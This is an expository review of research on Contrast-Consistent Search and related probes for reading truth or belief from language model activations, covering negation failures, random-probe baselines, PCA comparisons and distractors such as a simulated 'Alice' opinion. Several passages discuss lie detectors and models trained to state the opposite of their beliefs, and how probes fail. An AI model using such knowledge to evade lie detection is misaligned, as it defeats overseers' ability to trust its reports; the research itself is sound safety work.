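They then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. They left open the possibility that the task can be done in practice, since real data may have structure that a well-chosen bias can exploit, and asked researchers to state such biases openly and study them.

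Theorems 1 and 2 leave CCS in a similar position, but they apply only to the CCS loss, while the theorem by Locatello and colleagues applies to any method that uses only the images. A different loss, such as one that also compared related questions, could rule out the W probe.

### Supervised probes on negated statements

Five months before the theorems appeared, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) described probes that achieved a very low CCS loss but had about chance accuracy, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They studied LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers that, like GPT-J, generates text from left to right. They took the activations at the last word of each statement from layers 52, 56 and 60.

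Levinstein and Herrmann began with supervised probes, following a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. Azaria and Mitchell had assembled 6,084 labelled statements on six topics (animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts), such as "Comets are icy celestial objects that orbit the sun." Levinstein and Herrmann added 10,000 statements about capitals. They trained small neural networks on all topics but one and tested them on the remaining topic. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, but these figures are somewhat inflated because they kept the most accurate of ten probes each time.

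They then turned some of the statements about facts and companies into negations, for instance "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." About half of the negated statements were true. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three layers:

| Accuracy (%) | Plain statements | Negations, after training on plain statements only | Negations, after training that included negations on the other topic |
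|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83 | 37–41 | 53–60 |
| Companies | 72–77 | 43–56 | 57–63 |

Probes trained only on plain statements did worse than chance in five of the six tests. They did not simply ignore the word "not", which would have made them about 18% accurate on negated facts, since they were about 82% accurate on plain ones.

For the last column, the training data included the labelled plain version of every negated statement in the test. When the test was on facts, the data also included 550 labelled negations about companies. Accuracy on the negated statements was still far lower than on plain statements. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some property that correlates with truth in plain statements but not in slightly different ones.

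They traced this to a general difficulty, which is that people can only label statements whose truth is clear to them, and on such statements truth coincides with many other properties, such as being "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community". A wrong label makes this worse by favoring probes that follow common opinion. For example, the facts dataset includes the statement that humans have five senses, which many people believe but which is not clearly true. This is ARC's human simulator problem, and it affects supervised probes even on simple topics.

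*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes the conclusion about negation, proposing that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. The paper tests this by training four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics and evaluating them on the negated versions, using Llama models of increasing ability with up to 70 billion parameters. If this is right, the results from LLaMA 30b reflect the limits of a model from early 2023 and should not count against probing in general. But the dispute concerns supervised probes, so it does not affect the theorems or the CCS experiments.

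### CCS on statements and their negations

Levinstein and Herrmann then trained CCS on pairs of a plain statement and its negation. Burns and colleagues had used such pairs to explain their idea, but the pairs in their experiments were mostly longer texts that ended in opposite answers.

Accuracy was between 50% and 57%, depending on the training run. Since the sign rule makes 50% the minimum, this is about chance. Yet the loss was very low. These results come from a network with one hidden layer of 100 units:

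| Layer | Total loss | Consistency term | Confidence term | Accuracy (%) | Mean output, plain | Mean output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 55.2 | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 56.8 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 50.2 | 0.389 | 0.601 |

A probe that gives the same value to every text has a loss of at least 0.2, so all three probes fitted the CCS condition closely. In layers 56 and 60, the mean outputs show that the probe gave nearly every plain statement a value close to 1 and nearly every negated one a value close to 0, so it had learned to detect the word "not". In terms of Theorem 1, it had found the property $h$ that equals 1 for every pair.

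In layer 52, by contrast, the low loss means that the probe gave most pairs confident and opposite values, but the plain statement got the high value in only about 39% of them. The probe had divided the pairs by some unknown property unrelated to truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann normalised the activations, which should have prevented the probe from detecting negation. But normalisation guarantees equal average scores only for a linear probe. A network with a hidden layer can still separate two groups with the same mean if they differ in some other way.

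They later corrected their account on this point. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter version posted online, adds results for linear probes, which had losses between 0.002 and 0.004 and accuracies between 53% and 56%. The journal version, *Still no lie detector for language models* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), credits Daniel Filan with pointing out that the linear probes could not separate plain from negated statements after normalisation. Training the probes still produced low-loss directions that had nothing to do with truth.

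The correction makes the result more worrying for CCS. If the probes had only detected negation, better normalisation might have fixed the problem. But the linear probes could not use negation, and they fitted the loss just as well. They may have had enough freedom to fit an accidental division of the pairs, since there are only 550 negated company statements and each activation vector in a model of this size contains several thousand numbers.

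The choice of layers is one reason not to read too much into the low accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann chose late layers because they expected a model to judge truth only after it had processed grammar and meaning. One reader of the online version objected that late layers deal mainly with individual tokens and middle layers with more abstract features. Another agreed and reported that the best probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model came from layer 22 of 80. Burns and colleagues had also found that middle layers worked better than the last ones on two of their models.

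CCS may also have failed because the activations contained no truth direction for it to find. Levinstein and Herrmann did not report results for a supervised probe trained on the same pairs, which would have tested this, and their other supervised probes did poorly on negations. The loss was still low, so a user without labels would not have known that anything was wrong.

### Why common belief is as consistent as truth

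Levinstein and Herrmann argued that better engineering would not remove the problem. For any proposition $A$, the probabilities of $A$ and of not-$A$ add up to 1. Let $A$ be "$x$ is true and most people believe $x$". Its denial is "$x$ is false or most people do not believe $x$", and the two probabilities add up to 1 just as they do for $x$ and its negation:

$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1$$

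This holds whatever the property $P$ is. They concluded that coherence cannot distinguish an internal representation of truth from representations of many other things.

However, the equation does not quite match the CCS test, which gives the probe $x$ and its negation rather than $A$ and its denial. Suppose $x$ is true but few people believe it. A probe that gives 1 only to sentences that are both true and widely believed would give 0 to $x$ and 0 to its negation, which is false. The consistency term for that pair would be 1, the worst possible value. To pass the test, the probe would have to treat the negation of $x$ as a denial that $x$ is both true and widely believed.

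Their other example, "$x$ is believed by most people", doesn't have this weakness. People who accept a statement usually reject its negation, so this feature has opposite values on the two halves of nearly every pair on which people have a settled opinion. It is also the feature that most worried ARC and Burns.

Adding more consistency checks would help only up to a point. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that testing all the laws of probability would exclude some properties, but they argue that it would not come close to isolating truth. *Relational Response Fields* (2026) proves a related result for checks on a model's written answers: if two sets of answers break the required relations in the same way, no procedure that uses only the violations can tell them apart, even if it is randomized. For example, such a procedure cannot detect a mistake that a model carries consistently through all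 its related answers. Consistency checks can still expose answers that conflict.

### Probe outputs and beliefs

Even a probe that finds truth might not show what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a CCS probe's outputs cannot be the model's degrees of confidence. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 are perfectly consistent but have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the outputs toward 0 and 1, however uncertain the model is. At best, the probe can show which statements the model accepts, but not how firmly it accepts them.

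One critique compares a probe to someone who can forecast share prices correctly every time by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe the forecasts, since he invests according to his own predictions. A probe might likewise extract accurate answers from activations that the model uses quite differently.

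They therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses the pattern in its task, and the pattern can sometimes misrepresent the property. High CCS accuracy is evidence for only the first condition, so it leaves claim 5 unsupported.

Despite these problems, Levinstein and Herrmann do not deny that language models have beliefs. They argue that tracking truth could help a model predict text, just as an investor may care only about her returns and still need accurate beliefs about companies. They were replying to critics who had argued that a system that only predicts the next word cannot be tracking truth. For Levinstein and Herrmann, whether a given model does so is an empirical question. One test they propose is to describe an urn with six yellow balls and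 four purple ones, then probe the statement that a ball drawn at random is purple. The right value is 0.4, so researchers could check for degrees of belief without finding statements that are certainly true or false.

Newer lie detectors use other methods, but a similar gap between accuracy and belief remains. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four detectors, including two activation probes, on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believe. Cooney had verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. All four detectors improved with model capability when a prompt told the model to lie, but both probes did much worse on the trained models. Only a detector that reads the written reasoning remained strong, partly because the verification favoured beliefs that appear there. Cooney concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

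## Where the accuracy comes from

If every yes-no property can satisfy the CCS loss, the loss alone cannot explain why the probes are so accurate. The other possible source of accuracy is the activations. If right and wrong answers are already far apart in the activations, many methods would find the difference, including those that use no logical constraints. Several experiments in 2023 tested this.

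### Roger's replication

In March 2023, Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* repeated the CCS experiments on UnifiedQA and GPT-J with new controls. Roger modified the code that Burns and colleagues had used for their paper, because both released versions contained major bugs. Besides the wrong ending on GPT-J's inputs, *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* lists a sigmoid missing from the probe. Without it, the probe's outputs are not probabilities, so the loss no longer measures what it should. This error is listed only for the GitHub version, so it may not have affected the published figures, but it would have affected anyone who tried to reproduce them from GitHub. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), which Roger co-authored, later provided a reviewed software package for the method.

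Roger kept only the datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy, so the activations were known to contain the answers. He ran each experiment from ten random starting points and confirmed that CCS is accurate under these favourable conditions.

He then trained a single probe on all the datasets together, and it did about as well on each dataset as a probe trained on that dataset alone. Burns and colleagues had reported a similar result. One probe for all ten datasets averaged 71.5%, compared with 71.2% for separate probes, and on T0 the shared probe raised accuracy from 77.6% to 84.8%. A linear probe with a thousand or more weights could in principle combine a different feature for each dataset, but that would not explain why probes trained on one dataset work on others. Together, the shared probe's accuracy and this transfer between datasets are good evidence for claim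 3, that a single direction works across tasks. Roger limited the conclusion to questions from standard language datasets and added that nobody knew whether the shared feature was the model's "beliefs", and Burns agreed.

### Random probes

In his forum post, Burns was impressed that anyone could do better than chance from unlabelled activations. To measure chance accuracy, Roger scored untrained probes with random weights by the same rule as CCS, which includes using the test labels to choose the sign. These probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets.

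The sign choice by itself explains very little of that score. Suppose someone answers $n$ yes-no questions by tossing a coin. The number of right answers averages $n/2$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$, and on average it misses $n/2$ by about $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ standard deviations. Taking the better of the two labelings turns every miss, high or low, into extra right answers, so the expected accuracy is

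$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{n}}{2}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}$$

If answers are chosen by coin toss, and all of them are flipped when fewer than half are right, the average score on 400 test questions is 208 right answers, or 52.0%. On the 200 test questions of COPA, the smallest dataset, it is 52.8%. Reaching 75% on 400 questions by coin toss would take 300 right answers, which is ten standard deviations above the 200 expected before any flipping.

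The remaining 23 points reflect structure in the activations. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so random probes would average 50% here too without the sign rule. But their scores would vary widely, because right and wrong answers form groups that a random direction partly separates. Some probes would score 75% and others 25%, and the sign rule flips the 25% probes so that they also score 75%.

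An idealised calculation shows how prominent the groups must be. Take the difference between the activations of the two halves of each contrast pair. Suppose that it equals a fixed vector $t$ if the first answer is right and $-t$ if the second is right, plus random noise spread evenly over many dimensions. If $t$ accounts for a share $v$ of the total variance, the average accuracy of a random probe, after the sign choice, is approximately

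$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}$$

A share of one half gives 75%, and a share of one tenth gives 60%. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, a probe pointing along $t$ would be almost perfect in both cases. Real activations are less tidy, but the calculation shows that a random probe can do well only if the difference between right and wrong answers is among the largest sources of variation in the data.

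In his reply to Roger's post, Burns similarly took the result as a little more evidence that accurate directions can be prominent. He was not very surprised to see it on UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, or on film reviews, but he doubted that it held for most models and datasets. He recalled a test of his own in which random directions had been close to chance in accuracy.

Burns objected to Roger's summary that CCS beats random probes, but "not by a huge margin". If accuracy rises from 75% to 95%, the error rate falls fivefold, from 25% to 5%. The objection is fair because training clearly improves accuracy, but the improvement is smaller than a comparison with chance (50%) suggests. Burns accepted that future work should use random probes as the baseline, and Farquhar and colleagues did so later that year. Roger's 75% isn't comparable to the 71.2% that CCS averaged in the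 original paper, because that average includes much harder datasets.

### Twenty probes at right angles

Roger used a procedure suggested by Nora Belrose to test Burns's hypothesis that a model has only a few truth-like features. He trained twenty CCS probes in sequence, requiring each new probe's direction to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones so that it couldn't reuse them.

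Average accuracy fell only slightly over the twenty rounds. On UnifiedQA, with all datasets combined, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. Roger concluded that there were at least twenty good candidates for the direction of the model's beliefs. In earlier experiments, he had also found that combinations of these directions often worked. Identifying the right combination would take at least twenty bits, one for including or omitting each direction, far more than the one to three bits Burns had imagined.

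Burns replied that the twenty directions could represent fewer than twenty features, because many different boundaries will separate two groups of points that lie far apart in a high-dimensional space. He cared about how many probes classify the examples differently, and he thought Roger's experiment did not show that there were many. If all twenty gave the same answers, choosing between them would require no extra bits of information.

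The accuracies partly support him. A probe with 92% accuracy and one with 91% can disagree on at most 17% of the questions, which happens if they never make the same mistake. But this bound holds only for questions like those in the test. Two probes could agree on nearly every film review and still disagree on questions where popular opinion is wrong, which are the ones that matter for telling a model's judgment from a human one. Roger's experiment did not compare probes on such questions, so the number of functionally different features remained unknown.

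Roger did find that CCS tends to learn similar directions each time it is trained. Across ten runs on one dataset, the directions often had a cosine similarity of 0.4 or more, at least where accuracy was high. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.03 of 0, so 0.4 is very unlikely to be chance. But it still corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees, so the probes were far from identical.

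### Removing the difference of means

Another of Roger's experiments seems at first to contradict the twenty probes. Using the labels, he computed the average activation of the true texts and that of the false texts. He took the direction $d$ from one average to the other, scaled to length 1, and removed it from every activation vector:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot d)\,d$$

Removing this direction reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%, leaving nothing that a linear probe could use. Removing the CCS direction had lowered accuracy by only one point.

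A toy example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose every true text lies at the point (1, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1). Either coordinate alone separates them perfectly, although the two are orthogonal. If the first coordinate is deleted, the second still works. But the difference of means points along the diagonal, and removing the diagonal moves all the points to (0, 0). CCS behaves like a method that finds one coordinate. Its loss doesn't favor the diagonal, because it depends on how well a direction separates the examples, not on whether removing that direction makes every other probe fail.

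CCS is unsuited to ablation experiments, in which researchers delete a feature from a model to see what that feature does, because deleting the CCS direction leaves nearly all the information in place. Burns agreed, and said that supervised probes were probably unsuitable too. As an improvement, he suggested using CCS to sort the examples into two groups and then taking the difference between the groups' means, which would need no labels.

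Burns also read the result as a sign that a model has functionally just one truth-like direction, but the discussion under the post gives reason to doubt this. One commenter generated artificial data with two separate features that each helped to predict the label, then removed the difference-of-means direction. No linear classifier did well afterwards. Removing this direction gives the two groups the same mean, so a linear probe usually cannot separate them well. Roger agreed that the effect was not specific to neural networks, but pointed to known exceptions in which a few extreme points shift the means. If most data would behave this way, the result is not evidence that a model has only one truth-like feature.

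### Inconsistent answers to new questions

Claim 4 implies that a successful CCS probe gives consistent answers. The original paper illustrated this with a histogram of the probe's outputs, most of them close to 0 or 1. Roger learned from Burns that the histogram showed outputs on the training questions. On test questions, Roger found many outputs near 0.5, and the loss was sometimes higher than the 0.2 a probe can get by giving the same output every time.

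The outputs near 0.5 did not come from cautious probes. Often a probe confidently rated both halves of a pair as true, or both as false. Suppose it gives 0.99 to the "yes" half and 0.95 to the "no" half. The loss for that pair is

$$(0.99 + 0.95 - 1)^2 + 0.95^2 \approx 1.79$$

which is about nine times that of the constant answer. Yet the combined score is the average of 0.99 and 0.05, or 0.52, so the probe answers "yes". If "yes" is right, the pair counts as a success. This is how a probe can be accurate on new questions while badly violating the condition that defines it.

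Roger attributed the violations to overfitting, meaning that the probe had adapted to chance features of the training questions. Training already included a small penalty on large weights, and removing it made the test loss much worse and lowered accuracy somewhat. He recommended using more data or a stronger penalty to find a feature that behaves like truth.

Burns acknowledged that the paper should have labelled the figure, but thought the distinction between training and test questions mattered less for a label-free method. Someone who wants answers to questions that humans can't answer can train on those questions, since the training doesn't require known answers. Burns described CCS as a way of clustering examples and said he cared much more about the accuracy of the clusters than about the loss.

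On this view, CCS is still useful, but part of the explanation for its usefulness no longer holds. If CCS is a clustering method, logical consistency is one way of finding the clusters, and how much it matters depends on whether other clustering methods do worse.

### Contrast pairs without the CCS loss

Scott Emmons argued in May 2023 that the original paper already showed that nearly all of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs, and that standard methods are enough once the pairs are built. Burns and colleagues had tested two such methods in that paper, both of which use the difference between the normalised activations of the two halves of each pair.

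The first, PCA on differences, uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most. It then places each pair along that direction and assigns the two sides of zero to the two answers. The second, bimodal salience search, looks for a direction along which the pairs form two tight groups. It minimises the variance within the groups relative to the total variance, so that stretching a direction does not make it look more important. All three methods in the table use the test labels to choose the sign.

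| Accuracy (%) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| PCA on differences | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| Bimodal salience search | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 70.2 |

On average, PCA reaches 98% of the accuracy of CCS. PCA scores 20.1 points above the 50% expected by chance and CCS scores 21.2 points above it, so PCA achieves 95% of the gain. Emmons suspected that the remaining difference might not come from the loss, because CCS can shift its decision boundary, whereas the other two methods fix theirs at zero.

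T0, which the average leaves out, is an exception because PCA does 12 points worse than CCS on it. But bimodal salience search does slightly better than CCS on T0, so a method without the CCS loss can succeed there too.

The simpler methods also share much of the robustness behind claim 2. On UnifiedQA, the misleading prefix lowered the accuracy of zero-shot prompting by 9.5 points but that of PCA by only 2.1, while the accuracy of bimodal salience search rose from 80.0% to 83.4%. Averaged over the five models, accuracy changed by no more than 0.1 points for either PCA or bimodal salience search. PCA varied somewhat more between prompt templates than CCS did (a standard deviation of 4.1 points compared with 3.2), but less than zero-shot prompting.

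Contrast pairs help so much because they remove most of the variation that the researcher is not looking for. Both halves contain the same review or passage, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the effect of its topic, length and style. Normalisation then reduces the effect of the answer word. The remaining difference mostly depends on how the answer fits the question, and may well reflect whether the answer is right. Burns and colleagues noted that the approach resembles a 2016 method for finding a gender direction in word vectors, which applied PCA to differences between pairs of words. Researchers chose those pairs by hand, and the design of the pairs in CCS also relies on human knowledge about what to look for, even though no one labels the answers.

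Balanced training data also helps. Burns and colleagues used training sets in which both answers were right equally often, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS and other methods based on contrast pairs do worse without this balance.

The same idealised model shows one reason. When "yes" and "no" are right equally often, normalisation leaves a difference of $t$ for half of the pairs and $-t$ for the rest. If "yes" is right 90% of the time, subtracting the means also removes $0.8t$, which leaves $0.2t$ for most pairs and $-1.8t$ for the others. The variance due to truth falls to 36% of its balanced value, so another feature can more easily become the largest source of variance. Balancing a dataset requires labels, which aren't available for questions whose answers are unknown.

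### How different PCA and CCS are

The success of PCA does not show that consistency is irrelevant, because PCA rewards a form of it. Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the scores of the two halves along some direction. Normalisation makes both scores average zero, so the variance that PCA maximises is

$$\mathrm{Var}(s^+ - s^-) = \mathbb{E}[(s^+)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(s^-)^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[s^+ s^-]$$

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when the two scores have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. Emmons used this decomposition in his argument and credited it to Belrose.

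Farquhar and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their point when they write that PCA ignores the consistency structure entirely. But any feature that changes strongly between the two halves can produce a large variance, even if it is unrelated to truth. The decomposition makes the similarity between CCS and PCA less surprising, but it doesn't make either method more likely to find truth.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods on other models, including Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters that generates text from left to right. With ordinary prompts, PCA and k-means, a standard clustering method, did at least as well as CCS across Chinchilla's layers, and their results varied less between runs than those of CCS at the layer used for the main experiments. Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 runs, while the original procedure kept only the one with the lowest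 loss, and this difference puts CCS at a disadvantage in the comparison.

Farquhar and colleagues also measured how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer. If two methods have accuracies $a$ and $b$ and their errors are independent, they agree on a fraction $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$ of the questions, which is 74% for accuracies of 90% and 80%. CCS and PCA agreed more often than this formula predicts in every combination of model and dataset tested, so the two methods tend to make the same mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues took this as support for Emmons's view and as a sign that the consistency condition has little effect.

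Any two good methods should share some mistakes, since both will fail on ambiguous or mislabeled questions. The overlap between the mistakes of CCS and PCA is therefore weaker evidence than the accuracies, which show directly that someone can replace the CCS loss without losing much accuracy. Comparing these mistakes with those of a supervised probe would show how much of the overlap is specific to CCS and PCA.

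EleutherAI, a research group, described CCS results as highly variable across runs, datasets and models, and used PCA on differences as the basis for its own successor method. Schouten and Bloem rewrote the CCS objective as an eigenproblem, the kind of calculation that underlies PCA. The new version can be solved exactly, without training from random weights, and it performed similarly to the original.

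These experiments reproduce the accuracy in claim 1 and give evidence of a shared direction across familiar tasks, as in claim 3, but they do not support claim 4's explanation of why CCS works. The probes succeed because contrast pairs make the difference between right and wrong answers prominent, and the CCS loss is one of several ways to find it.

### What a gap between probe and output means

Information may be prominent in a model's activations without appearing in its output. Burns and colleagues argued that CCS finds knowledge distinct from what a model outputs, partly because the probe was more accurate than the output. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined whether such a gap in accuracy supports that conclusion. Earlier researchers had compared the gap to deception, in which a model represents a statement as false but outputs it anyway, and Liu and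 colleagues looked for other explanations.

The study tested GPT-J and GPT2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, on three datasets. BoolQ contains general yes-no questions, SciQ contains science exam questions, and CREAK contains true and false statements of fact. The probes were trained on labeled data, so the results apply to CCS only by analogy. In the table, a dash means that combining the probe with the model's output did not improve on the probe alone.

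| Accuracy (%) | Model's output | Supervised probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | – |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ, GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK, GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | – |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe was more accurate every time, but the margin varied widely. Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by each side's confidence and identified three patterns.

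In the pattern called confabulation, the model's output is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. The probe may give the right answer a probability of only 55% and still count as correct, but it has not uncovered a fact that the model was withholding. Such a probe is better calibrated, which means that its confidence matches how often it is right, so answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, while its outputs were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ.

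Heterogeneity means that the output and the probe are good at different questions. To test for this, Liu and colleagues took a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities, choosing the weight on 500 labelled examples. The average was more accurate than the probe in four of the six cases. On SciQ with GPT-J, it beat the probe by 1.9 points, even though the probe was already 4.5 points ahead of the output. The output includes correct answers that the linear probe misses, so some of the information must take a form that a linear probe cannot detect. These results do not fit the view that the activations contain the whole truth and the output is a corrupted copy of it.

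In the remaining pattern, which earlier work had called deception, the probe is confidently right and the output is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues kept the word in quotation marks and made no claim about intentions. They found a significant number of these cases only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. Confident disagreements between the probe and the output were rare on BoolQ and SciQ.

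Even on CREAK, the prompt may explain much of the gap. The outputs were at chance, and Liu and colleagues, who used one template per experiment, thought better prompts probably existed. The probes also had the advantage of training on many labelled examples, while the models received none. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, its output beat a probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe was still 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

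Not all of these explanations apply to CCS. It does not learn from labelled answers, so it gains much less from supervision. Good calibration is also an unlikely reason for its success, because Roger found it overconfident on new questions. Its advantage could still come from a poor prompt, or from the probe and the model being good at different questions. T5 accounts for most of the average advantage of CCS and did poorly when asked directly, so its case may resemble CREAK. To support claim 5 even in its limited sense, researchers would need to find questions that the probe reliably gets right and the model confidently gets wrong after a fair prompt. The average accuracies in the 2022 paper do not separate those questions from the rest.

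## Distractors that the probe learns instead of truth

If CCS works because right and wrong answers lie far apart in the activations, it should fail when some other difference is larger. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding features to the prompts that carry no information about the right answer. They used three of the datasets Burns and colleagues had used: film reviews from IMDb, yes-no questions about a passage from BoolQ, and encyclopedia topics from DBpedia.

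They used three models: Chinchilla, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL. T5-11B is the T5 model from the original paper, and T5-FLAN-XXL is a version of it trained further to follow instructions. They took activations from layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla and from the encoder in the two T5 models. They trained CCS, PCA on differences and k-means with 50 random seeds each, and compared the results with those of a random probe and a supervised probe. For CCS, the seed determines only the probe's starting weights.

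### Random words

The default prompt for film reviews shows a review and then a sentence about its sentiment, which ends in "positive" in one half of the contrast pair and "negative" in the other. The modified prompt adds a word after the answer, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. Both halves of a contrast pair get the same word. The probe takes its input from the activations at the last token, which is now the extra word instead of the answer.

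On Chinchilla, all three label-free methods classified the sentiment of the reviews well with the default prompt, but their accuracy fell to 50% with the modified prompt. PCA and k-means instead separated "Banana" reviews from "Shed" reviews with high accuracy. The CCS probes fell into two groups, and many identified the word with 100% accuracy.

A probe that perfectly tracks a randomly inserted word gets half of the sentiments right, which is no better than chance. Someone who checked only its accuracy on sentiment would therefore conclude that the method had found nothing, even though it had found the word. Farquhar and colleagues could detect this because they had inserted the word and could score the probes against it.

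The word's effect varied by dataset and model. Chinchilla's results on BoolQ were similar, although accuracy was not high even with the default prompt. On DBpedia, the right answer remained more prominent than the word, and PCA and k-means still found it, while CCS found the right answer with some seeds and the word with others. T5-11B's results on reviews and BoolQ were much like Chinchilla's, but with lower accuracy. On DBpedia, its label-free probes all scored around chance, even though a supervised probe could solve the task. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected, but some of its CCS probes also learned the word.

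### A stated opinion

Farquhar and colleagues accepted that no real dataset would have "Banana" or "Shed" at the end of its texts, so they tried a more natural distractor. The new prompt introduces Alice as an expert on the sentiment of film reviews and adds that everyone agrees with her and copies her answers. A randomly chosen sentence, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", follows the review. The prompt ends with the question "What do you think?", followed by "I think it is" and one of the two answers.

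On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion but not the sentiment of the review. Nearly all CCS seeds now gave the same result instead of splitting into two groups. A plot of the activations showed two large clusters, one for each opinion, with smaller groups inside them for favourable and unfavourable reviews. The model still represented the sentiment, but less prominently than Alice's opinion. The methods failed in the same way on other layers of Chinchilla.

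On Chinchilla and T5-11B, one mention of Alice's view was enough for the probe to learn her view instead of truth. On T5-FLAN-XXL, this happened only when the prompt repeated her view several times, with sentences such as "She says it's clearly positive." Farquhar and colleagues tried zero to seven mentions on this model and used five for their main results. They suspected that instruction training had made the model more robust.

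### An implied opinion

The prompt in the third experiment contains three worked examples in which Alice picks one of two topics for a short text. In the default version, she is right each time. In the modified version, she is right about an album but wrong about two companies, and the prompt includes an explanation that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids the answer "Company" and will do so again. The prompt then presents a new text with two choices and ends with the statement that Alice picks choice 1 or choice 2. Because her actual view of the new text is never given, a probe can follow Alice here only if the model has inferred from the examples how she would answer.

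Half of the texts were about companies, and half were from the other thirteen categories. Farquhar and colleagues chose the probe's sign using only the non-company texts. A probe that matched Alice on every text would be right on all of those and wrong on all the company texts. Over the whole set it would score 50% with either sign, so the usual rule could have reversed its answers and hidden the pattern.

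With the default prompt, the methods were accurate on both kinds of text. With the modified prompt, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's answer about companies but stayed accurate on everything else. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate about companies too, although a plot of the activations showed four clusters, which a method could divide by either the right answer or Alice's.

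This result held on only one of the three models. On T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy stayed high with both prompts. On T5-11B, with either prompt, CCS scored about 60% on texts that were not about companies and much higher on texts about companies. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that the T5-11B probes had mostly learned to recognise companies and could not tell the other thirteen categories apart.

### Why the probe must combine two features

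The random-word result puzzled Sam Marks, who had run his own experiments on truth directions. He raised the problem in the comments on a forum post where Farquhar, Varma and colleagues discussed their paper. Both halves of a contrast pair end in the same word, so a probe that detects "Banana" gives them the same value, whereas CCS rewards a probe for giving them opposite values.

The loss confirms this. If the probe gives 1 to both halves of a "Banana" pair and 0 to both halves of a "Shed" pair, the consistency term is

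$$(1 + 1 - 1)^2 = 1 \quad\text{or}\quad (0 + 0 - 1)^2 = 1$$

so every pair has a loss of at least 1, compared with 0.2 for the best constant guess. The probe would also be useless as a classifier, because its combined score is exactly 0.5 on every question:

$$\tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + (1 - 1)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[0 + (1 - 0)\right] = 0.5$$

Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that CCS had learned a different probe, the one that Theorem 1 constructs. Its output depends on the extra word together with the appended answer:

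| End of the text | Detects "Banana" | Combines word and answer |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 1 |

The probe in the last column gives opposite values to the two halves of every pair, so its loss is zero. Its combined score is 1 for "Banana" reviews and 0 for "Shed" reviews. The values in the column are the exclusive or (XOR) of two conditions, that the answer is "negative" and that the extra word is "Banana", which is true when exactly one of them holds.

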